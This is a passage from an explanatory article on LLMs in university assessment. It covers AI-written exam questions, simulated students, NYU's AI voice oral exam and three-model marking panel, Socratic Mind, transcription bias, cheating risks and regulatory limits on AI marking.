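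The judge rejected some irrelevant questions. For a biochemistry laboratory course, the LLM had asked which mistake in a report would most likely lead the instructor to return it unmarked. A student could answer this by reading the course guidelines, without knowing any biochemistry.

Students in 71 classes took the AI-written exams. Students in 20 statistics classes answered questions that experts had written for the Advanced Placement (AP) statistics exam, which American high-school students take for college credit.

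| | AI-written questions | AP questions |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,208 | 478 |
| Correct answers | 60% | 39% |
| Average difficulty (b) | −0.45 | 0.35 |
| Average discrimination (a) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Reliability where the exam measured best | 0.79 | 0.72 |

The AI-written questions were clearly easier, even though the LLM had kept only those it rated hardest. The two sets separated stronger from weaker students about equally well, and the gap in discrimination could be due to chance. Professionals wrote the AP questions, so this is an impressive result for a model that is now well out of date.

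The comparison was not a randomised experiment. The AI-written exams covered many subjects, while the AP questions covered only statistics. On average, about 17 students took each AI-written exam, which is enough to judge the whole set of questions but not any single question. Instructors could also set the exam as homework, where students could have asked an LLM for the answers.

Isley and colleagues' measure of ability also mixed general quantitative skill with knowledge of the course. To put all the classes on one scale, they gave every student the same test of general quantitative reasoning at the start of the semester, then estimated a single ability for each student from that test and the final exam together. A final exam question that rewarded general quantitative skill would therefore look discriminating even if it showed little about what the student had learned in the course.

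In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025), students of natural language processing answered 17 questions written by GPT-4o. Experts rated the questions' quality 4.5 out of 5, and the students rated it 3.8. The paper concludes that the questions can match human-written ones. But they were very easy, with an average difficulty of −4.31 and an average discrimination of 0.75. By the formula above, a student of average ability would have about a 96% chance of correctly answering a question with those values, and a student with an ability of −1 would have a 92% chance.

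A correct answer to a question like that provides almost no evidence of understanding. If all 17 questions had the average values, the method that Isley and colleagues used would give the test a reliability of only about 0.26 for an average student. The real test may have been more reliable, because a few extreme questions may have pulled the average down. Even so, experts gave high ratings to questions that nearly everyone could answer, which is another reason not to rely on the opinions of Lee and colleagues' nine instructors.

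Experts can also fail to notice that a question is too hard. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026) cites comparisons in which students sometimes scored lower on LLM-written questions that experts had reviewed favourably than on other questions.

These trials show that an LLM can write good questions for a whole class to answer. The questions were fixed, and most or all of them were unrelated to anything the students had written. A follow-up question to Maya also has to fit what she has just said without repeating or correcting it, which none of these trials tested.

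### Can simulated students stand in for real ones?

If software could predict how students would answer a new question, we would know how hard it was before Maya saw it. The obvious method, asking an LLM how hard a question is, works badly. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead had LLMs answer 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, an American survey that publishes the share of students who got each question right.

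For each question, an LLM played a class of fourth-, eighth- or twelfth-graders. Of the simulated students, 25% were below the basic skill level, 35% were basic, 25% proficient and 15% advanced. Giving them varied first names improved the predictions of how real students would do, though the researchers aren't sure why. The share of simulated students who answered correctly correlated with the share of real students who did at up to 0.75 in fourth grade, 0.76 in eighth and 0.82 in twelfth.

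Acquaye and colleagues found that models that were worse at mathematics were often better at simulating students. They suggest that a strong model has difficulty producing realistic mistakes. Qwen2.5-32B could solve 93% of the questions, and its correlations with real students were between 0.51 and 0.62. Gemma-2-9b could solve 72%, and its correlations were between 0.61 and 0.74. But Llama-3-8b, which could solve 81%, had a correlation of about 0.43, lower than both. Being worse at mathematics evidently doesn't guarantee a better simulation, so a university would have to check each model against real students before trusting it.

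A question's difficulty is also easier to predict than its discrimination, which is how well it separates students who understand from those who don't. A question can be hard because it requires a deep idea or because its wording confuses everybody, and only the first kind discriminates. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs can predict discrimination, using 793 reading questions from Cambridge English tests, each with a figure for how well it had separated stronger from weaker learners.

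The researchers tested 42 LLMs, each with four different instructions. One instruction set no role, and the others told the model to answer as a low-, medium- or high-proficiency learner. When the models were asked to estimate discrimination directly (how well a question separates stronger learners from weaker ones), their estimates typically had a correlation of 0.01 with the real figures among questions at the same level of English. The best of the 168 combinations of model and instruction reached 0.17. Showing three of the models worked examples taught them the usual range of the figures but did not help them rank questions at the same level.

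Chen and colleagues then treated the 168 combinations as students. A question counted as discriminating if the combinations that did well on the other questions at that level also tended to get it right. The resulting discrimination scores correlated at 0.23 with those from real students, which explains only about 5% of the variation in how the questions ranked. Most of the signal came from some models being better readers than others. Models told to act as weak learners did not reliably miss the questions that weak learners miss.

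Teachers need that same prediction for follow-up questions. Maya's teacher, for example, needs to know whether a student who has only memorised "there is no variation" would get stuck on the question about leaves, but an LLM playing that student may be unable to keep information about genes out of its answers. Challen and Zilles avoided this problem by using an invented procedure, but a teacher has to ask about real biology.

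Globerson and colleagues tested Vantage on simulated participants. One LLM played a participant with a fixed skill level, and another rated the conversation. The ratings were closer to the fixed level when an LLM steered the conversation than when the conversation wasn't steered. But nearly every simulated participant in the steered conversations showed evidence of the skill, which the researchers considered a bit too ideal. Versions of Gemini both played the participant and rated the conversation, so the ratings may have matched the fixed levels partly because the models associate similar language with, say, a level 3 collaborator.

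Simulated students are still useful for finding faults. Challen and Zilles's uncooperative simulated student, which never volunteered a fact, exposed the leak in their examiner. Real students can supply the missing figures over time if a university keeps asking the same questions. Each year's answers to the question about leaves would improve the estimate of its difficulty, and students' later examination results would show whether the question picks out those who understand.

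## Can an AI conduct and mark the questioning?

A university that lets an LLM write follow-up questions still needs someone to ask them, listen to the answers and decide the marks. Teachers at an online workshop on computing assessment raised this problem of scale more consistently than any other objection to oral assessment, according to the workshop's report, *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026).

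Early tools automated only part of the work. With Sherpa, a 2023 tool from Stanford University, students answered spoken questions about a reading, and the teacher judged the recorded answers. In December 2025, two teachers at New York University (NYU) used AI systems to both question a class and mark its answers in a final examination.

### A voice examination at NYU

Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, report that students on their course about managing AI products handed in clear, well-argued work, but many could not explain a single decision from their own projects when the teachers questioned them in class. A supervised written examination would have kept AI out, but the teachers thought it would not allow open-ended questions about each project.

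They examined 36 students in December 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. Students took the examination at home at any time within a nine-day window and recorded themselves on video. The conversations averaged 22 minutes in the first class and 30 in the second.

Speech-recognition software turned each answer into text, an LLM generated the reply, and a synthetic voice read it aloud. One AI agent checked the student's identity and a second asked about the student's project. A third discussed one of eight cases from the course, such as Zillow's home-buying programme, in which sellers had more information about their homes than the company's algorithm did.

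One team had designed software that reads a contract and highlights hostile clauses before the customer signs. The agent was instructed to ask for a product's main measure of success, then for another measure that might get worse if the team focused too much on the first. Next it would ask whether false alarms or missed cases did more harm, and how the worse error would affect a user. If an answer was vague, the agent was to press for a number or an assumption. A student could learn the main measure of success from an AI-written report, but she would have to reason about the product to answer the other questions.

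The agent had only a summary of each project, so it couldn't ask about a particular slide or figure. Ipeirotis and Rizakos go too far in arguing that students cannot improvise consistent answers about decisions in work they did not do. A student can study a teammate's work, or an LLM's, until she can defend it, so the examination is better evidence of understanding than of authorship.

Marking cost about $0.29 per student in the first class and about $0.96 in the second, where the teachers used a more expensive model to settle the final marks. A $99 monthly subscription covered the speech. A larger class would use up the subscription's allowance, and a 30-minute examination would then cost about $3.40 in total. The teachers estimate that two human examiners at $25 an hour would have cost about $750 for the first class, or roughly $21 per student. Writing a new examination and its rubric also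 took four to eight hours.

### Instructions that the examiner did not follow

The LLM examiner had instructions never to ask two questions at once, but in the first class, 31% of the turns in which it asked anything contained two or more separate questions. One student had to name the product's user, the decision the product would change, the main measure of success and a measure that might get worse, all in one reply. For the second class, the teachers added a program that detected such turns and made the LLM try again, which cut the share to 11%.

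The instructions also told the examiner to choose a case at random. In the first six days, it chose Zillow for six of seven students. After the teachers removed Zillow from the list, it chose a case about predictive policing for 14 of 22 students over the next two days. Students who compared notes could have prepared for the likely case. For the second class, ordinary code picked the case at random, and no case was used for more than 8 of the 37 students.

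Other problems resembled mistakes that human examiners make. When students asked the AI examiner to repeat a question, it tended to rephrase the question, which could change its meaning. It also treated five seconds of silence as a dropped call and asked "Are you there?" while students were thinking. Raising the limit to 15 seconds did not end the interruptions, and the teachers plan to try 30. The teachers in Rowe's studies got much fuller answers by waiting three seconds, but a student defending a whole project may need longer.

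The first version spoke in a copy of a professor's voice, which the teachers had made from a conference speech. Students found it aggressive and condescending, and one suggested, "Make it less mean." Replacing it with a calm stock voice ended the complaints.

Any of these faults could lower a mark for reasons unrelated to the subject. The teachers therefore told the marking models to ignore hesitation and, when a question had several parts, to mark only those the student had answered. Students lost no marks for the parts they missed, but the marks couldn't show how a student would have answered a single clear question.

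### How three models settled on a mark

Three LLMs (Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5) marked each transcript separately. Each gave 0 to 4 points on each of five criteria (framing the problem, measures and costs, risk and ethics, designing experiments, and communication) and had to quote the transcript in support of every score. The models then read each other's scores, reasons and quotations, without knowing which model had written them, and could revise their own marks if they gave evidence. Finally, Claude read everything and decided the mark out of 20.

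For a student on the contract project, one model lowered its score for framing the problem to 3 because another model had pointed out that the student never considered the product's knock-on effects. It kept its 4 for risk and ethics, citing the student's plan to pass difficult cases to in-house lawyers. It also defended a 3 for measures and costs, on the grounds that the student's mental arithmetic, which gave 60 instead of 62.5, was close enough to show an understanding of the trade-off.

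The models agreed much more after this exchange. In the table, alpha is Krippendorff's measure of agreement beyond chance, and 0.80 is the usual threshold for good agreement.

| | December 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on which all three models agreed exactly, before reading each other's reasons | 29% | 49% |
| The same, after revising | 74% | 86% |
| Alpha before | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Alpha after | 0.86 | 0.90 |

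### Why agreement is not accuracy

McManus and colleagues studied physicians' examiners who marked without conferring. The examiners' agreement was therefore better evidence that their marks were right than if they had conferred, which would have made their marks similar whether or not they were right.

In the first class, the average marks were 16.3 from Gemini, 13.7 from GPT-5 and 13.0 from Claude before the models were shown each other's reasons. Afterwards, Gemini's average fell by 1.3 points, Claude's rose by 0.9 and GPT-5's by 0.3. Ipeirotis and Rizakos accept that the marks may simply have drifted towards each other, but think the models were responding to arguments, partly because the most lenient model's marks changed the most.

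The most lenient model also started furthest from the mean of the three averages, which was 14.3. Gemini and Claude each moved about two-thirds of the way towards that mean, which barely changed. The averages would show the same pattern if the models had moved towards each other's marks without weighing any arguments. A good test would be to show the models each other's marks without the reasons and see whether they moved just as far.

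Models can also agree because they make the same mistakes, so a panel that agrees more often can be less accurate. Suppose that each of three markers wrongly passes 30% of the students who don't understand a subject. If their mistakes are independent, all three agree about only 37% of these students, and a majority vote wrongly passes 22%. If the same fluent answers mislead all three, they agree about all of these students, and a majority vote wrongly passes 30%.

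Claude and GPT-5 agreed almost perfectly after revising, with an alpha of 0.97 in the first class and 0.99 in the second. This may be because both judged the transcripts well or because similar training gave them the same habits. Dropping Gemini would have raised the panel's agreement and made it look more reliable, but the teachers kept it because its lenient marks meant the other two had to justify the points they took off.

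The teachers check a transcript themselves when Claude's and GPT-5's marks differ by more than one point out of 20, or when Gemini's mark is more than two points from their midpoint. In the second class, this rule flagged one of 37 students. It can't catch a mistake that all three models make.

### Comparisons with human marks and other results

The instructor and a teaching assistant also marked all 36 examinations from the first class. The instructor's initial, independent marks were closest to those of Gemini, which the other two models had outvoted. After reading the stricter models' evidence, the instructor accepted most of their deductions. Ipeirotis and Rizakos suggest that teachers give credit for what they know a student understood, even when the student didn't show it in the examination. They may be right, but the instructor, like the models, changed position after reading someone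 else's reasons.

The teachers call this comparison informal and say a proper test would have experts mark a random sample without seeing the models' marks. They have not compared the marks with students' results on other tests or in later courses.

The closest they come to validating the marks is a change between the two classes. The first class averaged 1.94 out of 4 for designing experiments. The teachers realised they had spent too little class time on the topic and gave it more, and the second class averaged 2.70. A mark that rises when teaching improves probably measures something real, but the second class also had different students, an examiner that asked clearer questions and a newer version of Gemini, any of which could have raised the average.

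At the University of Illinois, the live chat examiner had been too generous to prompted answers. Two models later reread ten complete transcripts and agreed on the grade for seven. The teachers, Challen and Zilles, had agreed on six of the same ten, so the models were about as consistent as the teachers, though not necessarily as accurate. The best evidence linking AI marks to an outside measure is still from Bar-Ilan University, where an LLM's marks for students' explanations of their code correlated at 0.42 with the students' average grades.

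### Learning with Socratic Mind

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) have studied a similar tool, Socratic Mind, mainly for its effect on learning. According to Georgia Tech, Ray Hung began developing it as a master's student, on the principle that people who understand something should be able to explain it. Teachers supply opening questions, model answers, a rubric and common misconceptions. The LLM then asks follow-up questions until the student's answer seems clear enough. Students can speak or type. In an early pilot with 600 students, people still did the marking.

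In *Socratic Mind*, Lee, Hung and colleagues (2025) tested the tool in an online introductory programming course in spring 2025. They randomly assigned 579 students to an optional extra-credit assignment with the tool in either the third or the fourth unit. They analysed only the 171 who finished it on time and completed a survey, so the two groups were no longer strictly random and the results describe students willing to do extra work.

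Quiz scores fell as the course got harder, but in a statistical model the estimated fall was 3.3 points smaller for students who had used the tool. The model showed no benefit on the tests, in which students had to write programs. The simplest comparison is the third unit's quiz, when only one group had used the tool. That group averaged 79.1 and the other 77.3, a difference that could be due to chance. By the fourth unit's quiz, both groups had used it.

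Students' impressions of how much they had learned were a poor guide to their results. In the group that used the tool first, students who felt they had learned more tended to score lower on that unit's quiz (a correlation of −0.30) and test (−0.35).

Reboot Foundation's *Using AI to Bring Back Oral Exams and Deepen Critical Thinking* (2026) says that 2,000 Georgia Tech students tried the platform in 2025, and that a study published in July 2026 found that its users learned more and improved their critical thinking. The study is almost certainly the trial of 171 students, because the article's quotation from it matches Georgia Tech's abstract for that trial. The quoted sentence is about improvements that students perceived. Of those who answered a question about critical thinking, 62% reported an improvement, but the researchers didn't test their critical thinking.

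A second paper, *Scaling Socratic Dialogue with Generative AI* (Lee, Yilmaz Soylu and colleagues, 2026), found that productive students persisted across assignments and had richer exchanges with the tool. These findings are about engagement, so to show that the tool measures understanding, researchers would have to compare its assessment of each student with that student's score on the supervised quiz that followed.

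Other 2026 work has the same gap. Khan, Topham and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-assessment of assessment*, built a prototype in which an LLM writes ten multiple-choice questions about a student's submitted document and marks the answers. Sixteen of the 20 people who tried it thought universities could feasibly use it, but the researchers did not compare its scores with human marks. The LLM takes the questions and the correct answers from the submission, so a student whose essay said moths turned dark because they needed to might get a mark for repeating the mistake, unless the teacher checking the questions noticed it.

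### What the software hears

The models that mark a spoken examination read a transcript, so any word the transcription software mishears becomes part of the student's answer. Lee and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which a student explains how Python programs handle errors. In the transcript, the student talks about an "accept" function, but the Python word is "except", which sounds almost the same. The tool asked which word the student meant, and the student confirmed it was "except". An examiner that didn't ask could have marked a correct answer as wrong.

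Some students face this risk more often than others. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 400 studies. One found that commercial software transcribed second-language speakers less accurately than first-language speakers in automatically scored job interviews. Others found that test takers' first languages affected the scores software gave their spoken English. Speech recognition also makes more errors with speakers of African American English, and voice assistants often fail people who stutter. Software that treats a pause as the end of an answer cuts off people who pause in mid-sentence.

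Before the NYU examination, several students worried that the system wouldn't understand their accents. Afterwards, one international student described a different difficulty, expressing thoughts in English under pressure. Ipeirotis and Rizakos note that an LLM can often work out a misheard word from its context, but they didn't measure how often it did. For the second class, they displayed a live transcript so that students could correct errors. This protects second-language speakers from some mishearings, but it also gives them something else to read while they think.

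Even with a perfect transcript, marks could be biased if the models gave higher marks for fluent, confident phrasing. The NYU teachers have not checked whether the marks are equally accurate for different groups, and 73 students would be too few to detect anything but a large bias. Gemini's general leniency is easier to detect because it shows up in the class average, whereas a bias against a few students might not.

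This bias is easier to test for in a model than in a human examiner. Researchers could rewrite a student's answers in less fluent English without changing the content, then have the models mark both versions. Each marking would cost less than a dollar, and the models would have no record of the first version when marking the second.

### How students reacted

The NYU teachers surveyed students after the examination but before releasing their grades. Thirty students replied in the first class and 32 in the second.

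| Share of students | December 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that the examination tested their actual understanding | 70% | 66% |
| Agreed that the questions were clear | 33% | 78% |
| Agreed that the examiner felt fair | 33% | 56% |
| Felt comfortable speaking to an AI | 23% | 44% |
| Found it more stressful than a written examination | 83% | 63% |
| Thought it measured their understanding worse than a written examination | 50% | 41% |
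| Thought it measured their understanding better than a written examination | 20% | 22% |
| Would prefer a written examination in future | 57% | 53% |
| Would prefer a human oral examiner | 27% | 19% |
| Would prefer an AI oral examiner | 13% | 25% |

The Reboot Foundation article reports that 70% of the first class thought the oral exam tested their understanding better than a written test would, but the question behind that figure didn't mention written tests. When another question asked students to compare the two, far more of them favoured the written exam.

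Opinions improved after the teachers fixed some of the examiner's faults, so those faults probably caused part of the first class's dislike. All nine students who had taken an oral examination before found the AI one more stressful than a written one, so unfamiliarity with oral examinations doesn't explain the stress well. However, some students with accommodations for anxiety found it less stressful than their usual examinations.

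More students in the second class complained that adapting the questions to their answers was unfair, because they wanted everyone to get equally difficult questions. Only two of the 73 asked the teachers to reconsider their grades, and neither got a higher one. That suggests students accepted the results, but students who don't know how well they did can also accept a wrong grade.

### Outside help

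A student who takes an exam run by an AI at home can get help from another person or another AI system during the exam. Follow-up questions make a rehearsed speech less useful, because each question depends on the last answer, but they do little against a helper who also hears the questions. NYU's students had to record themselves on video, which makes help from another person riskier. Ipeirotis and Rizakos say they know of no certain way to stop a fluent student from repeating an AI system's answers.

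Typed answers raise the same problem. Socratic Mind logged when students pasted in large blocks of text, and students who pasted more tended to submit more text in total (a correlation of 0.51). Lee and colleagues treat long answers as a sign of authentic participation, but some of the pasted text may have come from another AI system. Some may equally have been the students' own code.

At Illinois, a model rereading one transcript detected a marked difference in style between a student's casual messages and polished answers. The difference is a reason to question the student again in person, but a student may just write more carefully when answering than when asking for help.

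Supervision solves much of this problem. Challen and Zilles's students took their end-of-semester chat examination under supervision, on university computers that blocked other software. One supervisor can watch a roomful of typed conversations, so the cost should stay far below that of individual oral examinations. Spoken conversations would be hard to run in a shared room. Typing also removes the problem of accents, but it puts slow typists at a disadvantage. Supervision reduces students' freedom to choose their own time, which students in both NYU classes praised more than anything else. Challen and Zilles recommend using unsupervised conversations for practice and supervised ones for marks.

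### Who decides the mark

Regulators have generally been more willing to let AI help with marking than to let it mark alone. Ofqual, England's examinations regulator, said in 2024 that using AI as the only marker of a student's work would not comply with its rules. The European Union's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, so they must have human oversight.

Khan and colleagues surveyed 117 academics in 2024, mostly in Iraq, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates. About 72% favoured using AI for automatic assessment, but only 48% said their institution had specific policies on students' use of AI tools, let alone on marking by AI.

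Human oversight can also be minimal. At Illinois, where the grades didn't count, students saw them as soon as they finished, and the instructor read none of the transcripts during the semester. At NYU, where the examination did count, the rule was to send a person only the transcripts on which the models disagreed. That would have been one of the second class's 37, and the other 36 marks would have come from the models alone.

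A university could have teachers mark a random sample of transcripts as well as the flagged cases. If they marked one transcript in ten without seeing the models' marks, the sample would be four transcripts in a class of 37 and 100 in a course of 1,000. Teachers could then estimate how often the models are wrong when they agree, which they can't learn from the flagged cases.
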